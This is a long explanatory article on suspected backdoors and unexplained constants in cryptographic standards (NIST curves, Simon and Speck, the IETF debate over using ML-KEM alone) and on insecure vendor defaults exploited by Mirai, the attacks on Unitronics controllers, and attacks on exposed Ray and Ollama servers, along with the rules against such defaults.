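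Odd constants can also be mistakes. Meijer and colleagues noticed that TEA3's S-box gives the same output for two different inputs, while one possible output never appears. The repeated and missing values differ by one bit, which looks like a copying error. One cryptographer told Zetter that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor", but Leander's team found no way to exploit it. If the derivation had been published, anyone could have recalculated the table and settled the question.

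### The seeds behind the NIST curves

The origin of NIST's curves, which include P-256, is only partly explained. The equation for P-256 is y² = x³ − 3x + b, where b is a 256-bit constant. Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, produced the curves in the late 1990s. For each one, he hashed a 160-bit seed to obtain b and checked that the curve met the published requirements. If it didn't, he needed another seed.

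NIST published the successful seeds, so anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they produce the right values of b. As with the optional procedure for Dual EC's points, this shows that Solinas did not just pick a convenient b. But the seeds are unexplained strings of 40 hexadecimal digits. According to one widely repeated account, Solinas made them by hashing English sentences and later could not remember the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward of about $12,000 to anyone who could recover the sentences.

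Even an unexplained seed would have been enough for Dual EC's points, since trying many seeds doesn't reveal the secret number. But a dishonest designer can use repeated tries to choose a weak curve. If the NSA knew of a kind of weak curve that nobody else could recognise, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

Suppose one curve in a million had this secret weakness. The designer would need to try a million seeds on average to find one. The chance of finding at least one weak curve would be about 63% after a million attempts and about 95% after three million. With 2^160 seeds available, the designer would not run out. The published seed would look like one chosen honestly, because hashing makes every attempt look random.

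### BADA55

Designers usually address this distrust by deriving constants from something familiar, such as π or the square root of 2. In *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2015), often called the BADA55 paper, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They played a dishonest designer who has to persuade the public that a curve came from an innocent procedure.

A designer can justify many different procedures for generating a constant. The procedure could start from π, e or cos(1), use any of several respected hash functions, take more or fewer digits, and put a counter before or after them, starting at 0 or 1. Twenty independent decisions with two reasonable options each give 2^20, or 1,048,576, procedures, which is enough to look for a one-in-a-million weakness. The designer then publishes only the procedure that produced the weak constant, with a sensible reason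 for every step.

To prove the point, the researchers used cos(1) to produce a curve whose constant, in hexadecimal, contains the digits BADA55. That string should appear in a 56-digit constant about once in 330,000 attempts. The curve has no known weakness. The string stands in for a rare property that the designer wants and nobody else can recognise.

They then estimated how much freedom real procedures left. Brainpool, a set of curves that a German-led group generated from π and e, could have concealed a weakness found in only one in a million curves. For curves that Microsoft researchers had proposed with tighter rules, the figure was one in a hundred thousand. These estimates depend on a judgment about what the public would accept as natural, and they don't accuse either group of cheating.

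### Is there any reason to distrust the NIST curves?

Nobody has found a weakness of this kind in the NIST curves, or any class of weak curves common enough for such a search to find one. The known weak classes are far rarer, and simple tests exclude them.

Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes develop this reply in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015). A designer could find weak curves by trial and error only if there were an immense number of them. If one curve in a million were weak, about 2^236 values of b would give a weak curve for P-256's prime alone. Koblitz and Menezes think it unlikely that mathematicians would have overlooked such a large family since the 1990s.

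The NSA also recommended some of these curves for classified American information in 2005. That would have been reckless if they had a weakness of this kind, because a foreign mathematician who discovered the same theorem could have exploited it immediately, without needing a secret number. Dual EC was a much better backdoor because using it did require a secret number, so it is a poor guide to what the NSA did with the curves.

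It therefore seems reasonable to keep using the NIST curves, though trust in them rests on decades of failed attacks and not on how their constants were chosen. There is little reason to accept unexplained constants in a new standard. Bernstein's Curve25519, a popular alternative, uses the constant 486,662 because it was the smallest number that met his published requirements. Someone could still question the requirements, but they leave a designer much less room to search for a weak curve than a 160-bit seed does.

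### Simon and Speck

Distrust eventually kept the NSA from getting a standard approved. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two families of fast, simple ciphers for small devices, under its own name. It then asked ISO to standardise them. Outside cryptographers studied both and found no attack on any full version.

Delegates from several countries nevertheless objected. Atul Luykx and Tomer Ashur, a Belgian delegate, later described the dispute in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck Block Cipher Families*. The NSA had at first published little about why it chose the ciphers' structure and constants, or about its attempts to break the ciphers. Delegates asked for this information and found the answers inadequate. Reuters reported in 2017 that the opponents included American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, and that some cited Dual EC as a reason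 for suspicion.

The NSA withdrew the smallest versions and kept only the strongest, but the proposal still lacked enough support, and the ISO committee abandoned it in April 2018. Google had added Speck to the Linux kernel for cheap Android phones that were too slow for AES, but a few months later it dropped that plan in favour of its own design.

The opponents had no evidence of a backdoor, and the ciphers may well be sound. A different ISO committee included both in its standards for radio tags that same year. But the committee that refused them didn't have to prove they were unsafe, because other ciphers for small devices were available and their designers had explained their design choices.

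## Could covert influence still shape a standard today?

Covert influence could still shape a standard today, although planting an unexplained constant would be much harder than when the NSA supplied Dual EC. NIST chooses its most important algorithms in public competitions, and IETF participants debate documents on mailing lists that anyone can read. But NIST's staff still decide which algorithm wins, and IETF chairs still decide whether a group has answered an objection. For example, cryptographers have been arguing since 2025 over whether the IETF should publish a way to use ML-KEM in TLS without a second algorithm.

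### How NIST and the IETF decide now

After the 2014 review, NIST promised a more open process, and the choice of post-quantum algorithms was the biggest test of that promise. Cloudflare, which helped test the candidates, reports in *NIST’s first post-quantum standards* (2024) that NIST launched the competition in 2016, received 82 submissions the following year, and narrowed them over several rounds to four winners in 2022. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* adds that NIST published drafts for comment in 2023, changed little before issuing the first three standards in August 2024, and kept evaluating other algorithms as possible backups.

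The main benefit of a competition is that outsiders get years to attack the candidates. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, counts 48% of the 69 first-round designs as broken by now. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still reviewing. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), Anthropic found the attack with an AI model, and HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme.

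Outsiders see less of what NIST does with this information. Its staff decide how much security to trade for speed. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the public doesn't hear those conversations.

The IETF works differently, because anyone can join a working group's mailing list. A document passes through these stages:

1. The group's chairs ask whether it wants to adopt a draft.
2. When the draft seems finished, the chairs issue a "last call" for objections within the group.
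3. If they find rough consensus, they send the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which is made up of the directors of the IETF's technical areas. The IESG holds another last call for the whole IETF and then decides.

Someone who disagrees with a working group's decision must first take it up with the chairs, then with the area directors, and then with the IESG.

Under the IETF's rules, 51% of a group is too little for rough consensus, 99% is more than enough, and the chair decides whether anything in between qualifies. Even a large majority can fall short if nobody has answered a serious objection.

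| Decision | What an outsider can check | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| NIST picks an algorithm | Submissions, published attacks, NIST's stated reasons | How NIST weighs security against speed, and any private advice |
| NIST finishes a standard | Drafts and public comments | Which comments NIST accepts |
| An IETF group adopts or approves a draft | Every message on the list | Whether the chairs think the group has answered the objections |
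| The IESG approves a document | Comments and specialist reviews | Whether the IESG sees agreement across the IETF |
| Someone appeals | The complaint and the reply | Whether the complaint is valid, and which question to answer |

### How ML-KEM works

ML-KEM protects a secret by adding small errors to a multiplication. In a simplified example with small numbers, every result is the remainder after division by 101.

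1. The browser picks a small secret, 3, and a small error, 1. It publishes the number 37 and the result of 37 × 3 + 1 = 112, which leaves remainder 11.
2. The server wants to send a secret bit. It picks its own small secret, 2, and the errors 1 and −1. It sends 37 × 2 + 1 = 75 and 11 × 2 − 1 = 21, but adds 50 to the second number if the bit is 1, which makes 71.
3. The browser computes 71 − 3 × 75 = −154, which leaves remainder 48. This is close to 50, so the bit is 1. If the server had sent 21, the result would have been −2, which is close to 0.

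The errors prevent an eavesdropper from finding the browser's secret by division, though an eavesdropper can still find a single small number by trying them all. But in ML-KEM-768, the size that browsers commonly use, the secret consists of 768 small numbers, and a large table of public numbers replaces the 37. Finding the secret then means finding a particular nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody knows a practical way to do this at the sizes in the standard, even with a quantum computer.

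An unstructured table for 768 secret numbers would have 768 × 768 = 589,824 independent entries. ML-KEM builds its table from nine blocks, each determined by 256 numbers, so it needs only 2,304 numbers. This structure makes ML-KEM faster and its messages smaller, but it also gives attackers a pattern they could try to exploit.

For each key, ML-KEM software derives a new table from a random string and publishes the string. Because the standard doesn't specify a fixed table, ML-KEM has no counterpart to Dual EC's Q.

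### What the second algorithm protects

Hybrid key exchanges usually pair ML-KEM with X25519, which uses Bernstein's Curve25519. Both computers derive the session key from the two resulting secrets, so an attacker who has only one secret learns nothing useful.

| Method | If someone breaks ML-KEM | If someone breaks X25519 | If someone breaks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | Safe | Exposed | Exposed |
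| ML-KEM alone | Exposed | Safe | Exposed |
| Hybrid | Safe | Safe | Exposed |

A large quantum computer would break X25519, which is why the IETF needs ML-KEM. A hybrid of the two also protects connections if somebody finds an attack on ML-KEM that works on ordinary computers. If a product used ML-KEM alone, that attacker could read new connections and any old ones they had recorded.

This has nearly happened before. Bernstein cites SIKE, a post-quantum method that Cloudflare and its partners tested on what he estimates were tens of millions of TLS connections. Researchers later broke SIKE, eventually needing only 11 seconds for one of its larger key sizes. The connections stayed safe from ordinary computers because the experiment used SIKE alongside elliptic-curve cryptography.

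Adding X25519 to ML-KEM for extra protection increases the data exchanged by less than 3%. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) puts the two sides' combined messages at 2,272 bytes for ML-KEM-768 and 64 bytes for X25519.

### The dispute over ML-KEM alone

The disputed draft would define ML-KEM without an elliptic curve as a key exchange method for TLS 1.3. Its author, Deirdre Connolly, is one of the TLS group's three chairs and recused herself from judging it. In April 2025 the other two chairs, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, declared that the group had consensus to adopt the draft. Bernstein objected that there was no consensus and that the chairs had not explained how they reached their conclusion.

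Bernstein then spent months trying to get a ruling. By his account, an area director declined in June to consider the substance of his complaint. In October the IESG told him to refile it because one paragraph made it invalid. The area director rejected the new version for its format, citing a statement that the IESG had dated five days before Bernstein filed. Bernstein says he could find no announcement of it before then. On 17 October the chairs placed his messages under moderation for 30 days for "disruptive behavior". On 1 November the IESG reduced the complaint to one question, whether the chairs had properly called rough consensus. It sent that question to the same area director, who answered yes within hours.

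This is one side's account, but most of it concerns dated messages. It describes an appeals procedure in which an official who had already called the consensus clear took more than six months to answer a complaint. Such a procedure is a poor safeguard, whatever one thinks of Bernstein's manner or other claims.

The working group's first last call ran from 5 to 26 November. On 7 December, Salowey (2025), in *WG Last Call*, announced that the group lacked consensus to publish the draft as it stood. The largest group of participants wanted to publish it unchanged, a significant number wanted changes first, and a "small, but vocal" number opposed publishing it at all. The chairs asked for new text that addressed the reasons for preferring a hybrid.

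After two more last calls, the chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026. They put support at "roughly 7/10" of a subset of participants and refused to publish further analysis. That level of support is well within the range the IETF's rules leave to a chair's judgment. An outsider can count the supporters in the archive, but can't check the conclusion without knowing which participants the chairs left out and why they considered the objections answered.

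On 30 July, the IETF's steering group, the IESG, asked the whole IETF for comments by 13 August and said it planned to decide within weeks (*Last Call*, 2026). The day before the deadline, Melnikov marked the draft "Ready" on behalf of the IETF's security reviewers (*draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*, 2026). He explained that he was not a cryptographer and couldn't judge how secure ML-KEM was. He also had not followed the group's deliberations, and it wasn't his job to assess consensus. His review therefore did not address either of the questions in dispute. It is unclear whether the IESG has since approved the draft.

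### The case for publishing

Supporters reply that the IETF would only be describing something that already exists. Programs identify each key exchange method by a number called a code point, and ML-KEM used alone already has its own. OpenSSL 3.5 supports it in all three sizes, so refusing to publish would not stop its use. Supporters also say that other standards bodies need a stable document to cite. The IETF's registry would mark the method "N", meaning the IETF does not recommend it for general use. Melnikov gave this as one reason for having no concerns.

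These are reasonable arguments for writing the method down, but the "N" is weak protection because it is not a warning and a buyer may never look at the registry. The document would be "Informational", meaning it is not an internet standard, yet the IETF's usual cover text makes it sound like more than a private proposal. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, another informational IETF document, carries a notice that it "represents the consensus of the IETF community". A purchasing officer who reads that notice on the ML-KEM document would have no reason to suspect that people had argued over it for more than a year.

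There is also a practical case for using ML-KEM alone. In a message quoted below Salowey's announcement, John Mattsson of Ericsson explained that some network equipment drops a connection if the browser's opening message doesn't fit in a single packet. The browser's part of the usual hybrid takes 1,216 bytes, which is often too much, while ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, takes 800.

However, nearly all of that saving comes from choosing a smaller version of ML-KEM. Leaving out X25519 saves the browser only 32 bytes, and Mattsson calculated that a hybrid with ML-KEM-512 would take 832 bytes and still fit. He wished he had argued harder for that hybrid. The obstacle was that nobody had standardised it, and he expected it to take several years to reach a long-term release of OpenSSL. He also conceded that, for now, programming errors in ML-KEM might be a greater risk than quantum attacks on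 X25519.

Bernstein emphasizes the same risk. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), he asks what level of software error could justify "throwing away a broadly deployed low-cost mitigation". A hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM limits the damage from many such errors, because X25519 still protects the session if a bug exposes only the ML-KEM secret.

### Is the NSA buying weaker cryptography?

Bernstein's complaint begins with a much larger accusation, that "NSA is trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography." He points to the leaked budget document that listed influence over standards among the agency's aims, and to the NSA's power to set cryptographic rules for American military purchasing.

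The purchasing rules are public. The NSA's current list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, requires ML-KEM-1024, the largest size, for agreeing on keys in national security systems. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial products for those systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. The agency has said it has enough confidence in ML-KEM not to require a hybrid. Companies that want to sell to these customers therefore have a reason to support ML-KEM alone and to want an IETF document that describes how to use it that way.

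None of this shows that the NSA can break ML-KEM, or that it wants people to drop the second algorithm so that it can read their traffic. ML-KEM came out of an open competition and has no fixed constant that could hide a secret, so the agency would need to know of a mathematical attack or a common programming error that everyone else had missed. If it did, requiring ML-KEM for American secrets would be reckless, as with the NIST curves.

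Bernstein answers that the NSA has different rules for the data it really cares about. He cites one of its programmes, which requires two independent layers of encryption in case an adversary can exploit one implementation. The programme shows that the agency sees the value of a second layer, but it is not evidence that the NSA distrusts ML-KEM, because the layers guard against a faulty product and both can use the same algorithm.

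Bernstein also has a stake in the argument. He designed the curve in the usual hybrid and worked on NTRU Prime, a rival that lost to ML-KEM in NIST's competition. He is right that using ML-KEM alone gives less protection than a hybrid against an attack nobody has found yet, and the NSA's purchasing rules do create demand for that choice. But his claim about the agency's purpose is an inference from its past.

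Juniper's history gives a better reason to worry, one that doesn't depend on motive. Juniper reportedly added Dual EC to keep the Defense Department as a customer, then shipped it to everyone. A vendor could likewise add standalone ML-KEM for the American military and, despite the "N" in the registry, leave it switched on, or even preferred, for everyone else.

### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results it obtained using unreleased AI models. One described a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that is faster than any earlier method when the problems are large enough.

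The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published an assessment the same day. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and several had seen the results two weeks earlier. Some have a stake in the outcome, including Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design ML-KEM, but the panel explained in some detail why the attack fails in practice. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports the panel's finding that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking ML-KEM-512. The method gains an advantage only as the blocks in the table grow, whereas ML-KEM keeps its blocks at 256 numbers and gains strength by using more of them.

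The security company Trail of Bits reached the same conclusion in Ryan (2026), *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM among the strongest public-key algorithms. But The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the result "a limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses in structured lattices in future. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

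This result supports Bernstein's case for hybrids only indirectly. The new algorithm needs a quantum computer, and a machine able to run it could break X25519 far more easily, so adding X25519 would not help. However, ML-KEM's designers had taken comfort in the fact that the best known attacks did not use the lattice's structure, and Bernstein had warned against relying on this. At practical sizes, the best known attacks still do not use it. But Anthropic has now shown that the structure can help an attacker at very large sizes, and somebody may yet find a way to exploit it with an ordinary computer.

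According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the panel encouraged hybrids that combine schemes with "different mathematical foundations" and advised making each scheme easy to replace. Protecting against a quantum attack on lattices would require a second post-quantum algorithm that isn't based on lattices. The panel also wanted organisations to keep moving to the current standards, since waiting would leave them using methods that a quantum computer could break more easily.

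### The NSA's advisory

Two days later the NSA urged the operators and suppliers of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the agency referred to discoveries by several unnamed AI companies that affect current encryption. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US government offices said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

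Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has not been told what the discoveries are. It understands that there has been a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one widely used public-key system. Firefox will still prefer the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768. If a server doesn't support that, it will favour P-384, a larger elliptic curve, over X25519 and P-256. That order suggests concern about the smaller curves, although Mozilla declined to speculate.

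If X25519 turns out to be weaker than people thought, supporters of ML-KEM alone could argue that adding X25519 helps less than Bernstein claims. Such a discovery would also be a good argument for hybrids, because it would suggest that people can be wrong about which algorithm will fail first. Users of a hybrid gain ML-KEM's protection and keep whatever X25519 still provides, without having to decide whether to believe the NSA's undisclosed reasons for recommending the change.

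The advisory also complicates the charge against the agency. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA pointed readers to the hybrid methods in RFC 10024, an IETF document for TLS 1.3. An agency determined to get rid of hybrids would have had no obvious reason to do that. But the advisory's appendix repeats the requirement for ML-KEM-1024, so companies that sell to the military still have the same incentives. The events of that week also don't affect whether the TLS group had reached rough consensus in July.

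### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards. Once the European Commission cites one in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. The committee consists largely of experts sent by national standards bodies, many of whom work for technology companies or consultancies. A company that openly sends an engineer to argue for a looser test is lobbying. This may weaken the standard, but the other delegates know whom the engineer represents and can object. The influence would be covert if the engineer hid who was paying, or if the company knew that a clause left a gap it could exploit and kept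 this from the committee. Outsiders would find it hard to tell lobbying from covert influence because JTC 21, unlike the IETF, does not hold its discussions on a public mailing list.

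## How do insecure vendor defaults hand control to outsiders, and do rules against them work?

An insecure default hands control to outsiders because the vendor ships it in every unit. If every camera of one model has the same factory password, anyone who learns it can log in to every camera whose owner hasn't changed it. California and the UK now restrict shared passwords on new devices, and from December 2027 the EU will require most digital products to be secure by default. There is little direct evidence that these rules have reduced attacks, and most of them don't cover the AI software that attackers have exploited recently.

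### One discovery, many devices

An insecure default may be a password shared across units, an open port (a numbered channel through which a computer accepts network connections) or a login check that the vendor leaves switched off. Vendors usually choose these defaults for convenience. A shared password saves the factory from programming and labelling each unit separately, and support staff can read it out to a customer who has lost the manual. An open port lets a technician repair a machine without travelling to it.

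Vendors usually document these defaults and don't intend strangers to use them, so most aren't backdoors. But a default is still a hidden control point for an owner who never read the manual and so doesn't know that someone else can log in.

### Mirai

Mirai was malware that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016. Its operators used these devices to flood websites with traffic. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues measured its spread over seven months. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses and recognised Mirai's probes by a quirk in its code that other traffic would match only about once in 4.3 billion packets.

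The original version spread as follows:

1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted Telnet, an old method of remote login.
2. When one answered, Mirai tried 10 username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, Mirai sent the address and login to a server. A separate program then logged in and installed the malware.
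4. The new device began searching for others while it waited for orders to attack.

Ten guesses are enough because so many devices share the same few passwords. If a device accepts one of the 62 pairs, and Mirai picks every pair equally often, a single visit of ten guesses succeeds about 16% of the time. After 13 visits, the chance is about 90%. If each device had its own random password of eight lower-case letters and digits, there would be about 2.8 trillion possibilities, and learning one device's password would not help an attacker guess another's.

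Making a shared password complicated doesn't help, because anyone who finds it once can add it to a list. Mirai's list included "OxhlwSG8", a password nobody would guess, which the researchers traced to cameras associated with HiSilicon, a chip maker.

Mirai infected 834 devices in its first minute and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. By September 2016 it had between 200,000 and 300,000. The widely quoted peak of 600,000 came at the end of November, after a new variant began exploiting a software flaw in home routers, so default passwords don't account for all of those infections. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* makes this harder to see by placing the peak in September.

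Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password in place, so the device could soon catch it again. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, connected a video recorder to the internet and found that someone or something logged in with the correct password about every two minutes. Later attackers used longer lists of usernames and passwords. In one month, Arbor Networks' *Dipping Into The Honeypot* recorded 1,065 combinations, of which 1,005 were not on Mirai's original list.

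By late February 2017 Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. Much of the drop occurred on a few operators' networks, including Telefónica Colombia's, where the number of infected devices fell by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some operators intervened. An operator can block Telnet for all its customers at once, which is much quicker than persuading each of them to change a password.

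### The Unitronics controllers

In November 2023, hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers began taking over industrial controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. These small computers run equipment such as pumps and valves. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners link the hackers to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

The Unitronics controllers had a default password of "1111", according to iTnews' *US water facilities under attack, cyber agency warns*. They also used a default port, 20256, which made them easy to find. According to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), the attackers searched the internet for that port, then used scripts written for the controllers' own protocol to confirm what they had found.

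CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated 2024) reports at least 75 compromised devices in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems. All had the default password or no password. The attackers replaced each controller's program with an empty one, so the controller stopped doing its job. They also renamed the devices and changed the port to 20257, which kept the operators from reconnecting remotely.

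Seventy-five controllers is far fewer than the number of devices Mirai infected, but a single controller can matter to a whole town's water supply. The operators share the blame because they connected the controllers to the public internet, but CISA holds the manufacturer ultimately responsible. It adds that other companies may sell the same controllers under their own names, so an owner could read a warning about Unitronics and not realise that it applied to their equipment.

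Control Global's *CISA’s response to Iran hacking control systems in US critical infrastructures* objects that CISA singled out Unitronics when other manufacturers' default passwords are just as public, and argues that the advice should apply to every supplier of control systems. That seems right, since the attackers chose Unitronics for its nationality and could have used the same method against other brands.

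### Databases without a password

Older versions of MongoDB, a popular database program, often accepted connections from any network and didn't ask for a password. In 2015 John Matherly, the creator of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases holding 595 terabytes of data. In January 2017 attackers began deleting the contents of such databases and demanding a ransom for their return, and they hit tens of thousands within weeks.

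From version 3.6, released that November, MongoDB by default accepted connections only from the same computer. This is the right kind of fix, but it doesn't change the setting on old installations or stop people from opening new ones to outside connections. ZDNet reported in July 2020 that one attacker had left ransom notes in 22,900 exposed MongoDB databases.

### Ray and the attacks on AI clusters

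Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a group of computers called a cluster. A user submits a job through a web interface, and Ray runs whatever code the job contains. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was submitting a job.

Security researchers reported Ray's missing login check in 2023, and CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, lists it as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing check was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". Ray exists to run code that people send it, so Anyscale expected users to keep untrusted machines away from the whole cluster. It also feared that a login would make users feel safer than they were.

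MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the first known campaign against exposed Ray servers from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations among its targets. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers stole database passwords and companies' access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Stripe. Many victims had no warning. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains that most automated scanners didn't flag the problem because Anyscale disputed that it was one.

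A second campaign began no later than November 2025 and may have been running since September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe how it worked:

1. The attackers sent a job to many internet addresses, telling each machine to contact a website they controlled. Any machine that did so had shown that it would run their code.
2. They submitted further jobs to find out how many processors the cluster had.
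3. They used Ray's own scheduling feature to run their malware on every machine in the cluster.
4. They mined cryptocurrency with about 60% of the processors, which made the theft harder to notice, and had each machine fetch updated malware every 15 minutes.

Nobody knows how many Ray clusters are vulnerable. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide in March 2024, when Oligo, which sells protection for such servers, was reporting that thousands had been compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for Oligo, put the number of exposed servers in late 2025 at more than 230,000 in one place and more than 200,000 in another. They also called this a tenfold increase, which doesn't fit their earlier figure of a few thousand. Some of the exposed servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only some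 of the rest were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, so the large figure is a rough count of servers that an attacker could reach.

### Does the trusted-network defence hold up?

Anyscale has a coherent argument that nobody should expose to the public internet a program that runs any code it receives, even with a password. The company also stated its position openly in Ray's documentation. But a default has to work for people who don't read the documentation, and the attacks showed there were many of them.

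A later flaw is a harder test, because it affected people who had kept Ray off the internet. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that if a developer visited a malicious web page while running Ray on a laptop, the page could run commands on the laptop. To prevent this, Ray rejected requests labelled as coming from a browser, but Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that label. The browser should also have stopped the page from contacting a program on the laptop. The attacker got around this by making a web address point first to the attacker's server and then to the laptop, so that the browser treated them as the same site.

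Here the network was private, but a trusted program inside it carried the attacker's request. Anyscale fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0 in November 2025. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), versions up to 2.53.0 still let a web page delete jobs in some setups. In August 2026, CISA added the original flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

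By then Anyscale had changed its mind about authentication. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, conceded that relying on the network was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". Ray can now require a token, a secret string that must accompany every request. The default has changed in stages:

- **Version 2.52.0:** tokens are available, but only if the user switches them on.
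- **Version 2.59:** tokens are on by default for clusters that a script starts on a single machine. One common start command still creates an unprotected cluster if no token exists, although it displays a warning.
- **Version 2.61:** under the plan in Ray's development documentation, tokens will be on for every cluster unless its owner disables them.

Saglam's 2025 post called the new token authentication feature "opt-out", which would mean it was on by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* pointed out that it was off by default, and rated this 9.3 out of 10 for severity. But OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the CVE programme rejected the entry, partly as a duplicate of the 2023 one and partly because of "the vendor's product security model". The second reason lets a vendor keep an unsafe default out of the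 catalogue by declaring that the product was never meant to provide that protection.

Other companies made a safer choice. PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* describes a tool for running AI models that requires a token by default and generates one when it starts. Red Hat decided to enforce isolation and authentication for Ray in its own AI platform, so its customers don't depend on Ray's defaults. Tokens still don't replace a controlled network, as Ray's security guide warns, so it makes sense to use both.

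### Ollama

Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has a safer default than Ray had. It asks for no password, but it accepts connections only from the same computer. An owner can change one setting to use it from another machine, but then anyone else who can reach the owner's computer can use it too. Ollama's ready-made package for servers comes with this setting already changed.

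Counts of exposed Ollama servers also depend on the method. Cisco reported in September 2025 that a quick search had found about 1,100. In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries. Their figure covers 293 days of scanning, so it includes machines that were reachable only briefly, and it may count some machines more than once because home internet addresses change. A stranger who finds an exposed server can use its computing power for free or delete its models, and unsafe loading of model files may give them another way in.

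Unlike in Ray's case, many Ollama owners opened their servers to the network themselves. But the vendor chose to let them do so with a single setting, without requiring a password.

### Telling a planted default from a careless one

An investigator has to look at the circumstances to tell whether somebody planted an insecure default, because a setting like "1111" would look the same if an intelligence agency had asked for it.

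Who can use a weakness is one clue to whether an agency planted it. Anyone can use a password printed in a manual, so it would be a poor choice for an agency that wants to keep rivals out. But only someone who knew a secret number could exploit BSAFE's default random number generator.

Careless defaults, such as a shared password, nearly always save the vendor money or effort. A default that makes the product worse needs an explanation other than carelessness. BSAFE's default random number generator, for example, was far slower than the alternatives.

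Concealment is stronger evidence of malicious intent. The password that an intruder added to Juniper's firewalls was disguised as ordinary debugging code, so a programmer would be likely to read past it. A password added for technicians' convenience would not need a disguise.

Internal records can show who proposed the setting, who objected and what reason they were given. Ray is an easy case because Anyscale published its reasons and later reversed the decision in public. The vendor's response also matters, since a company that learns of a secret password and removes it from one product but leaves it in the next has more to explain than one that removes it everywhere.

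None of these signs is conclusive. An agency that didn't mind sharing its access could choose a default that looks careless, because the vendor could plausibly call it a mistake. But nothing suggests that anyone planted the defaults behind Mirai, the Unitronics attacks or the attacks on Ray. The Unitronics case also shows that a government can benefit from a default it didn't plant.

### What the rules require

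| Rule | Duty on defaults | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645, 2020 | Once a consumer device is set up, its passwords must be unique to it or chosen by the user | Nobody directly, because the standard is voluntary | None |
| California's SB 327, since January 2020 | Connected devices need "reasonable" security features, and a unique password or a forced change at first use counts as one | The state attorney general and local government lawyers | The law sets no fine of its own |
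| UK PSTI regime, since 29 April 2024 | Passwords on consumer devices must be unique to each product or chosen by the user | Office for Product Safety and Standards | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 a day |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Hardware and software must have a "secure by default configuration" | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
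| CISA guidance, 2023 | No default passwords: use random ones or force a change at first use | Nobody | None |

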